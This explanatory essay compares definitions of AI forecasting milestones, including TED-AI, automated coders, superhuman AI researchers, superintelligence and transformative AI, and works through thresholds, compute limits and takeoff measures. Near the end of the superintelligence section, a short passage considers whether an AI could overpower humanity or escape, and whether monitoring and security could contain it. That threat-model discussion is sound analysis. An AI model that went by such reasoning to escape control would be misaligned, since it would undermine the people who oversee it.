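A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the hardest case for his definition. Some engineers in the AI chip supply chain have spent years running one particular operation and know things about it that nobody has written down. An AI could be a better engineer in every general respect and still be unable to do one of their jobs on its first day. If many jobs are like this, TED-AI could arrive long after AI had overtaken people at everything that mattered. The commenter thought that developers would have made AI dominant at the most important tasks by then, and that it hardly mattered if some tasks in the old economy hadn't yet been worth the effort.

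Greenblatt agreed that his definition left this open. He said he now uses the term for an AI that employers in important fields, such as mechanical engineering and drone research, would strictly prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow job-specific experience.

This is a sensible fix, because a brilliant engineer from another company wouldn't know the plant either. But much of what makes someone a top expert is experience, and excluding all of it would leave the AI with very little to beat. A reasonable dividing line is whether the knowledge would still be useful at another employer. By that test, the AI can be excused for not knowing which valve sticks in cold weather, but it needs a feel for how valves fail in general. Many cases are less clear. A diplomat's understanding of one foreign minister is specific to a single relationship, but it may be most of what makes the diplomat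 good.

The AI Futures Project's test doesn't require such a line. The AI has three months to interview the engineer, study the plant's records and install sensors. That may not be enough, for example if the knowledge comes from faults that occur once every five years. The job can then fall into the 5% that the AI is allowed to miss, as long as such jobs are rare.

### A month of training on the job

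The same commenter imagined an AI that could take over an engineer's job only after a month of learning and help from that engineer. This AI fails Greenblatt's original definition if he meant that the AI must be better from the start. It meets the definition as he later explained it if it spends the month learning about that one workplace, and it passes the AI Futures Project's test. Greenblatt allowed about six months for people to integrate an AI into their work, but he introduced that allowance for systems that speed up AI research and didn't mention it in his definition of TED-AI.

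Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, which the commenter cited, uses a looser standard. It counts a task as "readily" automatable if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The commenter objected that a year is too long when the milestones may be only months apart. A system that qualified in January because of what it could do by December might be replaced twice before then. The commenter also doubted the profit condition. If AI labour is scarce and very valuable in research, using it for routine office work that it could easily do might be unprofitable, and people would keep those jobs for a while.

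Allowing more time to prepare brings the milestone forward, because a less capable system can pass. Three months is a compromise, long enough to learn most workplaces and short enough that the system is still fairly new at the end. However, the AI gets a single three-month period to prepare for nearly all American remote work, whereas a new employee can take that long to learn one job. Running many copies in parallel would help only if they could share what they learned.

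### Work that people want a person to do

Some remote work is valuable partly because a human does it. A reader at Astral Codex Ten gave the example of psychiatrists, who don't need to perform physical tasks but would be very hard to replace with a robot that says the same things. An AI could be better than any psychiatrist at choosing the right questions and treatments, but if part of the job is to be a person who listens, no AI can do that part, however capable it becomes.

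Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, but neither version of TED-AI includes that instruction. The 95% threshold allows for some remote jobs that depend on having a human do them, but if more than 5% did, AI could never reach the milestone. Greenblatt's "virtually all" has the same weakness and doesn't specify how many such jobs it allows.

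Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, has suggested a criterion that could help. When she describes what the most advanced AI could do in the physical world, she includes only goals she could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had been achieved. An alien could check whether a patient's symptoms had gone away, but might not understand why it mattered who had treated them. Applying this to TED-AI would keep the therapeutic result and drop the requirement that a person produce it. It would also drop some things that patients pay for, so the resulting milestone would describe ability but wouldn't predict who loses their job.

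### Where humans stay cheaper

Greenblatt wanted TED-AI to mark the point when human cognitive labour is obsolete, but he allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person. A commenter pointed out that these conflict, because employers will go on hiring people who can do a task for a fifth of the price. The commenter also noted that the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the AI's cost relative to a person's will vary by task. If it costs five times as much as a person at its worst task, it is probably far cheaper at most others, so people would be obsolete for most work but still competitive in a few areas.

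Greenblatt originally required the AI to cost half as much as the experts, and changed this to the limit of five times when he realised that prices would respond to the AI's existence. Suppose experts cost $100 an hour and a new AI does the same work for $50. As employers replace experts with AI, demand for chips rises and demand for experts falls. The AI's price might rise to $75 and the experts' fall to $80. The AI would then no longer meet the original requirement, even though it had not become any worse.

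Allowing a factor of five mostly avoids this, because the market pushes the two prices towards each other, and equal prices are well within the limit. Greenblatt also described another solution, which is to require the AI to be twice as cheap at the wages and computing prices that earlier trends would have led to without automation. This is stable, but forecasters would have to agree on those hypothetical prices.

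A requirement based on today's prices can also be less demanding than it sounds. The commenter noted that companies spend much less on computing than on human cognitive labour. Even if every dollar of computing produced two dollars' worth of work, there would be too little computing for AI to do most of the work, and most of the income would still go to people.

The AI Futures Project avoids prices by limiting the share of US computing power that the AI can use. Changes in wages and chip prices therefore don't affect whether a system qualifies, but changes in the amount of computing power do. If the United States doubles its stock of AI chips, a system that needs twice as many chips for each job will pass. The phrase "present day" prevents this only if it always means December 2025, when the group published the test. If it means the day of reading, the condition gets easier to meet every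 year.

### How much "virtually" matters

A reader of the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 commented on its blog that the group's short definition was "useless" unless it specified what "virtually" meant. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, when reaching 99% of that speed is much harder than reaching 98%.

The group had given a figure, 95% of jobs, a few months earlier, so the complaint applies to the short definition and not to the test. The comparison with light is only partly right. Going from 98% to 99% of the speed of light takes about 50% more energy, and no amount of energy is enough to reach 100%. By contrast, doing all of these jobs is clearly possible for some physical system, because people already do them. But the last few per cent could still take a long time.

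In their August 2026 model of coding automation, Lifland and colleagues have the share of coding tasks that AI can do rise along an S-shaped curve as AI improves. If the curve levelled off at 100%, people would always do some important tasks better, which they consider unrealistic. They therefore use a curve that would level off somewhere above 100%, so that it reaches 100% at a definite point.

The choice greatly affects how far apart the percentages are. The following table applies the same idea to jobs, using invented numbers. It shows how much longer AI would take to reach the higher thresholds if it took two years to go from being able to do 50% of remote jobs to 90%. The tasks column uses the earlier example of jobs made up of 20 tasks, with weaknesses scattered at random.

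| Share of jobs AI can do | Jobs it can't do | Share of tasks it must master | Time after 90% if the curve levels off at 100% | Time after 90% if the curve would level off at 105% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 99.5% | – | – |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 99.7% | 8 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 26 months | 13 months |

Moving the threshold from 90% to 95% delays the milestone by six to eight months in this example. Moving it from 95% to 99% adds another seven months on one curve and eighteen on the other. Nobody knows which curve better describes remote work as a whole. If AI acquires the remaining abilities all at once, perhaps because they depend on learning on the job, it could cross the three thresholds within weeks of each other.

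Forecasters have used all three figures. The definition discussed at Astral Codex Ten used 90% of knowledge-work jobs. According to the AI Futures Project, in November 2023 Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median for when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automatable. In its history of his AGI forecasts, the group includes this in the same series as his later forecasts for TED-AI, which needs only 95%. Since the later target is easier, the series slightly understates how far he had pushed back his expectations by January 2026.

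The percentage also determines which abilities an AI can do without. If 3% of jobs require some rare skill, an AI without it can meet a 95% threshold but not a 99% one. One critic of Kokotajlo's forecast reasoned similarly about software projects that take a skilled person a week. Such projects might make up less than 1% of remote work, but jobs that demand at least as much ability surely make up more, so an AI would need to be able to handle them.

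### What a fixed percentage leaves out

A figure such as 95% gives forecasters the same target and prevents a few jobs that are hard to automate from delaying the milestone for decades. The survey question on full automation of labour allows no such exceptions, which may help explain why respondents put it so late.

But a percentage of jobs counts every job equally. If one very large occupation, such as customer service, accounted for 6% of remote jobs, an AI that failed only at customer service would not be a TED-AI. An AI that failed at chip design, vaccine research and a hundred other small specialties could still be one, although its failures would slow progress far more. The computing condition doesn't correct for this, because it concerns only the cost of the jobs the AI can do.

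Cotra faced a similar problem with her milestone for automated AI research. An AI company would reach it if firing all its technical staff slowed its progress by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is "pretty arbitrary". She argues on Planned Obsolescence that definitions matter more the closer a milestone seems, and that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time left.

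She now prefers three thresholds, which depend on what would happen to a sector's output if people or machines disappeared from it:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines can still produce something. Farming hasn't reached this point, because tractors do nothing unless someone operates them.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would go up if the people left. Chess is already like this, since a human teammate can at best defer to the computer on every move.

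These thresholds are set at points where something changes instead of at an arbitrary percentage, and they weight each job by what it contributes. If an AI could do everything except one essential kind of chip design, output would collapse without the human designers, even if there were only a few of them. Supremacy is closest to Greenblatt's idea that human help is no longer relevant, but it is a stricter standard than dominating top experts, because an AI can be better than every expert working alone and still do better with an expert checking its work.

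The thresholds are hard to observe, though. Cotra thinks AI may already be close to adequacy at AI research, but she doubts anyone will notice when it reaches that point, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. A company can only find out what its staff still contribute by working without them, and it has little reason to try that until the answer is obvious.

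## Milestones before and after it: automated AI research and superintelligence

Once AI can do the jobs of the people who build it, it can speed up work on its successors, and every later milestone may come sooner. Most other remote jobs have little influence on how soon TED-AI arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore built their 2025 takeoff forecast around AI research and assumed that other abilities would improve alongside it, with varying delays. They concentrated on software because a company can use a better algorithm in its next AI almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes time to manufacture.

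Some forecasters divide AI research into implementing experiments (writing the code, running it and watching for problems) and selecting them (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). They expect AI to master implementation first, because developers can train it on enormous amounts of existing code and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

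### Automating the coding

The first milestone in *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Speed is measured by finished tasks, so an agent doesn't need to type or "think" 30 times as fast, and it may consist of several copies of a model working together. The leading company in the scenario has a projected research staff of about 1,700, so it would need to run about 50,000 agents. If they could divide up the work perfectly, they would get as much coding done as 1.5 million people who were each as fast as the company's best coder.

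The number of researchers here is the number the company would have employed if nobody had automated any research. Otherwise a company could reach the milestone sooner by laying people off, since it would then need fewer agents. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives nearly the same definition but counts research engineers instead of researchers, so two parts of the same project have slightly different targets. Neither version requires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

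This definition combines skill with speed and cost. An AI that matched the best coder at everything but worked only ten times as fast would not meet it, although it would transform the company. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project switched to the automated coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. An AI is an automated coder if, using 5% of a leading present-day company's computing power, it could replace all the human coders and keep the company's project moving as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

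In 2026 the AI Futures Project restated this as the point where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This applies Cotra's parity threshold to coding. The engineers may still have something to contribute at that point, though the phrase "replacing the project's entire coding staff" suggests otherwise. An AI that is excellent at most coding tasks but poor at a few might only match a human team when each works alone, and the two together could be much faster than either.

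The group's own estimates suggest that the difference is large. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported Kokotajlo's median guess that AI will be making engineers 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrives, and its full model gives 32 times. At the 20-fold figure, if the AI working alone were then only as fast as people working alone, a company that dismissed its engineers would lose 95% of its coding speed. A reader had asked that spring whether AI might speed up development tenfold before anyone could lay off the engineers, and these estimates imply that it will.

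### Automating the judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next. Further speedup would have to come mostly from better research taste.

To find out how much taste matters, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one staffed by people as good as its best and the other by people as good as its median. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Better taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. The sample was very small, and the answers were guesses about hypothetical companies.

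A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) originally meant an AI that could do the job of the best human AI researcher, with the same multiples of 30 for number of agents and speed. The December 2025 definition drops both multiples. It requires the AI's research taste to match that of an all-human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher. The AI may use 1% of the company's computing power for this, and it must also qualify as an automated coder, for which it may use 5%. Coding gets the larger share because companies currently spend more human labour on it than on thinking up and choosing experiments.

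The group's first and later forecasts for SAR therefore have different targets, and the later target is easier. The wording changed again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues described SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The world's best are a higher standard than the company's best. As with the automated coder, the test compares AI alone with people alone, so the group's short description, "making all human researchers obsolete", sets a stronger condition than the test does.

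The milestone beyond SAR is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the company's best researcher must be twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median one. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland measured these leads as multiples, so doubling a lead means squaring the multiple. If the best researcher's taste makes progress 3.25 times as fast as the median researcher's, a SIAR's taste must make progress 3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10.6 times as fast as the best researcher's. They rounded this to ten.

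| Milestone | What the AI must match or exceed | Share of the company's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | The best coder at 30 times the speed, with 30 agents per human researcher | 5% |
| Automated coder (December 2025) | The human coders working without AI | 5% |
| SAR (April 2025) | The best researcher at 30 times the speed, with 30 agents per human researcher | 5% |
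| SAR (December 2025) | The taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers | 1%, and 5% for coding |
| SIAR (December 2025) | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | As for SAR |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats AI research as one kind of work, rather than separating coding from taste as some forecasts do, and forecasts when AI will do 99% of it. This avoids having to measure taste, which nobody does well, but the model covers only the time until research is automated. Forecasting what happens afterwards requires an estimate of how far AI's taste will exceed people's, and how much that will help.

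### Grading AI by how much it speeds up research

Greenblatt's grades, such as "3x AI", aren't tied to a particular job, but they depend on how much a company can spend on AI, so he set that amount equal to its payroll. A company that pays $1 billion a year in salaries can spend another $1 billion a year on computing power for AI assistants. The assistants are 3x AIs if they help the company as much as tripling its employees' speed would. The baseline is a company limited to the AI of January 2023.

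This measures research labour, not research progress, and the two can differ greatly, as a calculation by Kokotajlo and Lifland shows. They imagined replacing every researcher at a company with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast, which is an acceleration of 30 by Greenblatt's measure. But each copy would have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of its own working time. Their rough guess was that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of their usual pace, and they extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Progress would therefore be about 30 × 0.22, or 7 times as fast. (Their formula gives 26%, which makes it nearly 8.) They based the 40% on a poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted downward.

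Greenblatt prefers to measure labour because progress also depends on factors other than the AI's capability. If two companies had the same AI and one had ten times as many chips, their progress would differ, but he would grade the AI the same at both. The grade is less useful for predicting when the next milestone will arrive, since that also depends on the chips.

One of Greenblatt's readers raised a more serious problem with his definition. Companies rely heavily on other AI systems to write training data and mark answers when they train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Training such models without that help may be impossible. A company that had to choose between an older AI for this work and employees who worked twice as fast might therefore choose the older AI. By Greenblatt's definition, the older AI would then be better than a 2x AI, even if it were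 very bad at research.

Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. He also suggested counting only research engineering, which companies could measure by giving AI to some engineers and not to others. The reader then raised the opposite concern, that an AI might be mediocre at what engineers usually do but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that progress accelerated sharply while its official rating was still below 2x. The reader proposed accepting either a doubling of ordinary research labour or overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast, whatever the cause.

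Kokotajlo and Lifland face the same problem, because they measure speed-up by comparing a company's software progress with and without AI help. The company without AI help may still use AI in a "static role", such as generating training data or being the subject of an experiment, but not to improve the training process or to think up and carry out experiments. An AI that writes thousands of new training exercises falls somewhere between the permitted and forbidden uses, and much of current AI development resembles this case.

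### Whether SAR comes before TED-AI

An SAR must also be an automated coder, so it can't arrive before the first automated coder. The two could arrive together, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be an SAR. The definitions don't set an order between SAR and TED-AI.

Greenblatt has said he wishes he had included SAR in his original list of levels, and he thinks it is probably less demanding than TED-AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview, he gave his reasons for expecting AI to master AI research early. Companies are trying hard to automate this work, and it suits their training methods. They can give an AI eight chips, have it train a small model repeatedly, and reward it for doing so more efficiently. In mathematics it is often impossible to tell how close an unfinished proof is to succeeding, but an AI trying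 to halve a model's training time can measure its progress along the way. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that some of the most valuable research doesn't fit this pattern. Scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power, took a long time to help companies train better models. Greenblatt thinks such ideas are simple compared with the deep concepts of mathematics. He thinks AI mostly lacks intuition about the messy details of experiments, and that practice on small tasks should help with that. He expects what an AI learns on small tasks to carry over to real research fairly well, "but not amazing[ly]". If he is wrong, people might still have to run the company's research even after AI becomes superb at training small models.

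TED-AI also requires the skills that an AI could lack and still automate AI research. Greenblatt's main example is vision. A reader of the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 asked whether TED-AI would have to design a mechanical assembly with hundreds of parts that fit together, can be manufactured and work as intended. Both definitions of TED-AI include this task because engineers do it on a computer, but an AI could do excellent machine learning research without being able to visualise mechanical parts. Patel's own tests included improving a process at the chip manufacturer TSMC and outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in the Texas politics of the 1940s. Neither task provides a quick score to train on. Greenblatt expects that AI will probably beat people at practically any job within a year of automating AI research. Automated researchers could spend that year working on AI's remaining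 weaknesses.

He thinks some ordinary jobs, such as editing Patel's videos, will be automated at about the same time as AI research. The timing for video editing depends heavily on how much effort companies put into video, so companies partly choose the order of the milestones.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI might take over general labour before AI research, because AI research needs such a broad set of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the breadth, but expect AI research to be automated early because companies have the strongest incentive to automate it, the data is easy for them to get, and nearly all of the work is thinking and typing. They add that coding has been among the jobs most susceptible to automation so far, though this is better evidence about coding than about research taste. But in August 2026, Brendan Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in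 which Anthropic's Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans" at research taste, at least on tasks with answers that the testers could check. If that holds up on less tidy problems, AI will automate research taste soon after coding.

The milestones' definitions also allow the order to reverse. An SAR must run on a small share of one company's computing power, but a TED-AI only has to be able to do any tenth of American remote jobs using half of the country's computing power. A system that needs a lot of computing power might therefore qualify as a TED-AI but not as an SAR. And because AI researchers hold far fewer than 5% of remote jobs, an AI that could do every remote job except theirs would still be a TED-AI. Neither case seems likely, but both would matter for takeoff, because TED-AI would have arrived without the feedback loop that makes SAR important.

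The AI Futures Project's model can't settle the question because it mainly simulates AI research and estimates the date of TED-AI from progress there, using a translation the group calls "very rough".

### Superintelligence as a distance

The group defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by extending the comparison behind SIAR to almost all work. Like a TED-AI, an ASI could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, but it would be twice as far above the best human at them as the best human is above the median professional. The earlier definition, in *AI 2027*, covered "every cognitive task".

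"Twice as far" needs a unit, because it isn't clear what being twice as much better at law would mean. In December 2025 the group gave a procedure:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the relevant human population, for instance by sampling from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentage of these people that the AI outperforms.
3. Convert the percentage into standard deviations above the median, using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. Outperforming 50% of people is 0 standard deviations, 84% is about 1 and 97.7% is about 2.
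4. Compare the AI's distance above the best human with the best human's distance above the median. The AI qualifies when the first is twice the second.

The unlimited population makes it possible to distinguish between AIs that outperform everyone in a real population. In a company of 1,000 researchers, an AI slightly better than the best researcher and one vastly better both outperform 100% of the staff. With unlimited parallel Earths, someone would beat the first AI, but finding anyone who could beat the second would take far more searching.

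If *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median, the condition is *s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)). Since *s*(median) is zero by definition, *s*(AI) = 3 × *s*(best), so the AI has to score three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human does.

The best of 1,000 people is roughly a one-in-1,000 person, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The threshold is three times that, or 9.3, and about one person in 10^20 would reach it. That is roughly a billion times as many people as have ever lived. Larger populations have more extreme best members, so the threshold rises:

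| People in the population | Best person, in standard deviations | Threshold, in standard deviations | How rare a person at the threshold would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 7 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10^45 |

These numbers measure how rare an ability would be among people, and converting that into how much the ability achieves requires a further assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025 that the value of a researcher's work is lognormally distributed, so each extra standard deviation multiplies it by the same amount. In August 2026, Lifland estimated that going from the median to the best researcher multiplies the value of taste by 4. Under that assumption and estimate, a SIAR's taste is worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's. For most other jobs, nobody has even a rough estimate of the multiple.

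Intuition is unreliable for abilities this far beyond today's best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that with 1,000 Earths, or a million, someone would have about ten times the research taste of today's best humans, which they said corresponds loosely to a SIAR. Their own assumptions give a much smaller gain. A million Earths, each with one company of 1,000 researchers, would have a billion researchers, the best of whom would be about 6 standard deviations above the median. If taste improves by a factor of 3.25 over the first 3.1 standard deviations and keeps improving at the same rate, that person's taste would be only about three times as good as that of the best researcher in one company. Finding someone ten times as good would take around 10^17 Earths. They called the passage highly speculative, and a distribution with more extreme outliers would require fewer Earths.

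There may be a limit to what any human brain can do, and the procedure breaks down there. An AI just above the limit would outperform everyone in even an unlimited population, so its score would be infinite and it would count as superintelligent with only a slight lead over the best possible human. The group avoids this in practice by extending a smooth curve past the best real people, but the threshold then depends on the curve's shape beyond the range of people who can be measured.

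Some jobs limit how well anyone can perform. The best bookkeepers may already keep some firms' accounts without error, in which case no AI can be twice as far above them as they are above the median bookkeeper. If more than 5% of remote jobs are like this, no AI can ever meet this definition of ASI, even if it is overwhelmingly better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

### Which people to count

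For SIAR, the population is the research staff of a leading AI company. For ASI, the population differs for each job, which is a problem. The table shows that an AI would need 7 standard deviations in a specialty with 100 practitioners and more than 14 in a profession with a million, only because the profession has more people.

The AI Futures Project therefore uses one population for all jobs. It defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the job. This makes the threshold higher in highly selective fields. Suppose that a million people take the SAT and the most talented 1% become physicists. Among the 10,000 physicists, the best is about 3.7 standard deviations above the median, so the threshold is 11.2 standard deviations, which one physicist in 3 × 10^28 would reach. Each physicist stands for 100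 exam-takers, so that is one exam-taker in 3 × 10^30. But if all one million had trained as physicists, the best would be at 4.75 and the threshold at 14.3, which one exam-taker in 5 × 10^45 would reach.

The results differ because a typical physicist is much closer to the best physicist than a typical exam-taker would be after ten years of training, so measuring from the exam-taker gives a longer gap to double. This baseline makes jobs comparable, but it relies on a population that has never existed, and nobody knows how good its median member would be at theoretical physics.

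### Better than anyone, or better than everyone

A large group of capable people can outperform even the best individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as roughly as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, which is far below TED-AI. ASI, by its definition, must outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The report's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year.

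The 2010 cut-off serves the same purpose as the January 2023 cut-off in Greenblatt's definition of TED-AI. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no AI could ever beat them. An earlier cut-off also makes the standard easier for an AI to meet, because the experts can't use later software and scientific results.

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuous scale and don't try to set an exact threshold. Their scale is inspired by a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors, proposed in 2007. That measure is an agent's average performance across every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues require only that ASI be far above AGI on the scale. They note that an AI at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks would lie between the two,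 so TED-AI belongs there.

They also considered calling an AI superintelligent once adding a large group of people made no difference to its performance, which resembles Cotra's supremacy threshold. They rejected this definition because people would still have to use the AI to produce things that people find worthwhile, and because it could set the bar much higher. People with powerful AI tools might still contribute something long after AI alone had overtaken every human organisation.

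DeepMind's definition of ASI and the AI Futures Project's require different strengths, so it is hard to say which is more demanding. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working together as a single system. A million copies of an AI no better than a top chemist, sharing everything they learn and never sleeping, might outdo the whole field of chemistry and so meet DeepMind's standard for that field. The AI Futures Project asks for work "qualitatively" better than the best human's, which more copies of a top chemist don't provide. Conversely, one AI with far better judgement than any human might be unable to match 20,000 people on a problem that consists mostly of labour, such as checking millions of records. If an ASI of either kind can be easily copied and can improve itself, the two milestones may be close together, but otherwise they could be years apart.

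Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters, which could mean humans individually or collectively. Some AI safety researchers want a separate name, such as "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. They consider this kind more dangerous and expect companies to use "superintelligence" for much weaker systems. Others reply that an AI only somewhat smarter than any human might be able to build the overwhelming kind within months or years if it had enough computing power, so people would need to deal with the overwhelming kind differently but not much later.

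An AI wouldn't need to be smarter than all of humanity to defeat it, because people can coordinate only a fraction of their combined intelligence against an opponent. But good monitoring and computer security could contain an AI that would otherwise escape. Whether an AI could overpower humanity therefore depends on the world's defences as well as the AI's capabilities, and forecasting when one could do so requires predicting both.

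## Reference points set by economic effect

Other definitions are based on how much AI changes the economy rather than on how it compares with people. A forecaster who uses one doesn't have to decide whether an AI that is superb at mathematics but poor at vision has reached the human level. But AI's economic effect depends on what people do with it as well as on what it can do, so the forecaster must predict both.

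### Transformative AI

Researchers described advanced AI by its economic effect before this approach had a name. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, with anticipating in 1965 machines that could replace people in any function within an organisation. Simon discussed these machines in purely economic terms.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

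- It could do all the work of human scientists, without help, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a change.
- It could do, without help and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main cause of such a change, for example as a surveillance system or a weapon.

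Only the test of jobs and wages can be applied when the AI arrives, because the others depend on what people later conclude about the cause of a revolution. But this test has two targets, one for jobs and one for wages. Much of the world's workforce does manual work for low pay, so AI without good robots might be able to do the work that accounts for half of the world's wages well before it could do half of the world's jobs.

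Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI, superintelligence or Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. An AI that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it couldn't do most jobs. In 2021 he named this route a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is broader than SAR, which only has to automate research on AI software. It is also easier to date than transformative AI, because it is defined by what the AI can do, and the revolution is a prediction about what would follow.

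Other writers soon used "transformative AI" for smaller changes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some people meant a change like electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others meant something far more drastic. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked, published a note to stress how large a change it meant. It estimated at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2036.

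The best-known forecast of transformative AI is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which had a median of 2050. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, and then estimated when someone could afford it. As the AI Futures Project notes, her official target was an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's. But her calculation estimates when AI could be capable enough, and she assumed that the impact would follow. When Tom Davidson later adapted her estimates to forecast AGI, he assumed that AGI would need ten times as much training computation as transformative AI.

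### From 20% to 100% of cognitive work

Davidson wanted a measure that would cover the years before AGI as well as its arrival. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI by the share of the world's cognitive work it could take over, and defines takeoff as the time that share takes to rise from 20% to 100%. The share is calculated as follows:

1. Divide all work into tasks and keep the cognitive ones, meaning anything that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak and working out its cause, but not turning the wrench.
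2. Weight each task by its economic value in 2020.
3. Add up the tasks that AI could "readily" perform, meaning that organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year.
4. Count those tasks as ones AI could readily *automate* only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does them.

World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about $50 trillion of that paid for human labour. AI that could automate 20% of that labour would be worth around $10 trillion a year, though Davidson thinks this figure is a little high because some of the pay is for physical work. Automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year. Since estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, he concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even 1%.

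Counting tasks avoids a difficulty with counting jobs. A reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023) worked on a human resources team of eight and expected that AI would soon let two people do all of the team's work. The reader asked whether that meant AI could do 75% of the jobs or had just made the team more productive. By Davidson's measure, AI would be doing about 75% of the team's work, assuming all eight were paid the same, even if it couldn't do any one person's whole job.

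The weights also keep an AI from scoring well by mastering many trivial tasks. But pay doesn't reliably show how much other work depends on a task, so failing at a small but essential specialty such as chip design would barely lower the score.

Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% would be too low, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The choice matters because AI might reach 20% in a way that doesn't lead to 100%. In a companion post, also called *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed. A takeoff that began when farm machinery reached 20% of those tasks would still not have reached 100%.

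Tom Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute, adjusted upward for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

These figures are for tasks in the whole economy. When he counted only tasks in AI software and hardware research, his median was five years. He expected AI to automate that research first, so it would be able to do 20% of the research before it could do 20% of the world's cognitive work. The five-year period therefore starts earlier than the period for the whole economy.

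Davidson's endpoint also differs from other forecasters'. He requires AI to do every task as well as a human professional, a lower standard than TED-AI's top experts, but he allows no exceptions. Many narrow AIs can also reach his 100% threshold together. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff all the way to superintelligence, which Davidson expected less than a year after AGI. A "three-year takeoff" from Davidson therefore ends with less capable AI than one from the AI Futures Project. A reader who assumes his three years include the arrival of superintelligence will expect it too soon, by less than a year on his estimate.

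### A year to adapt

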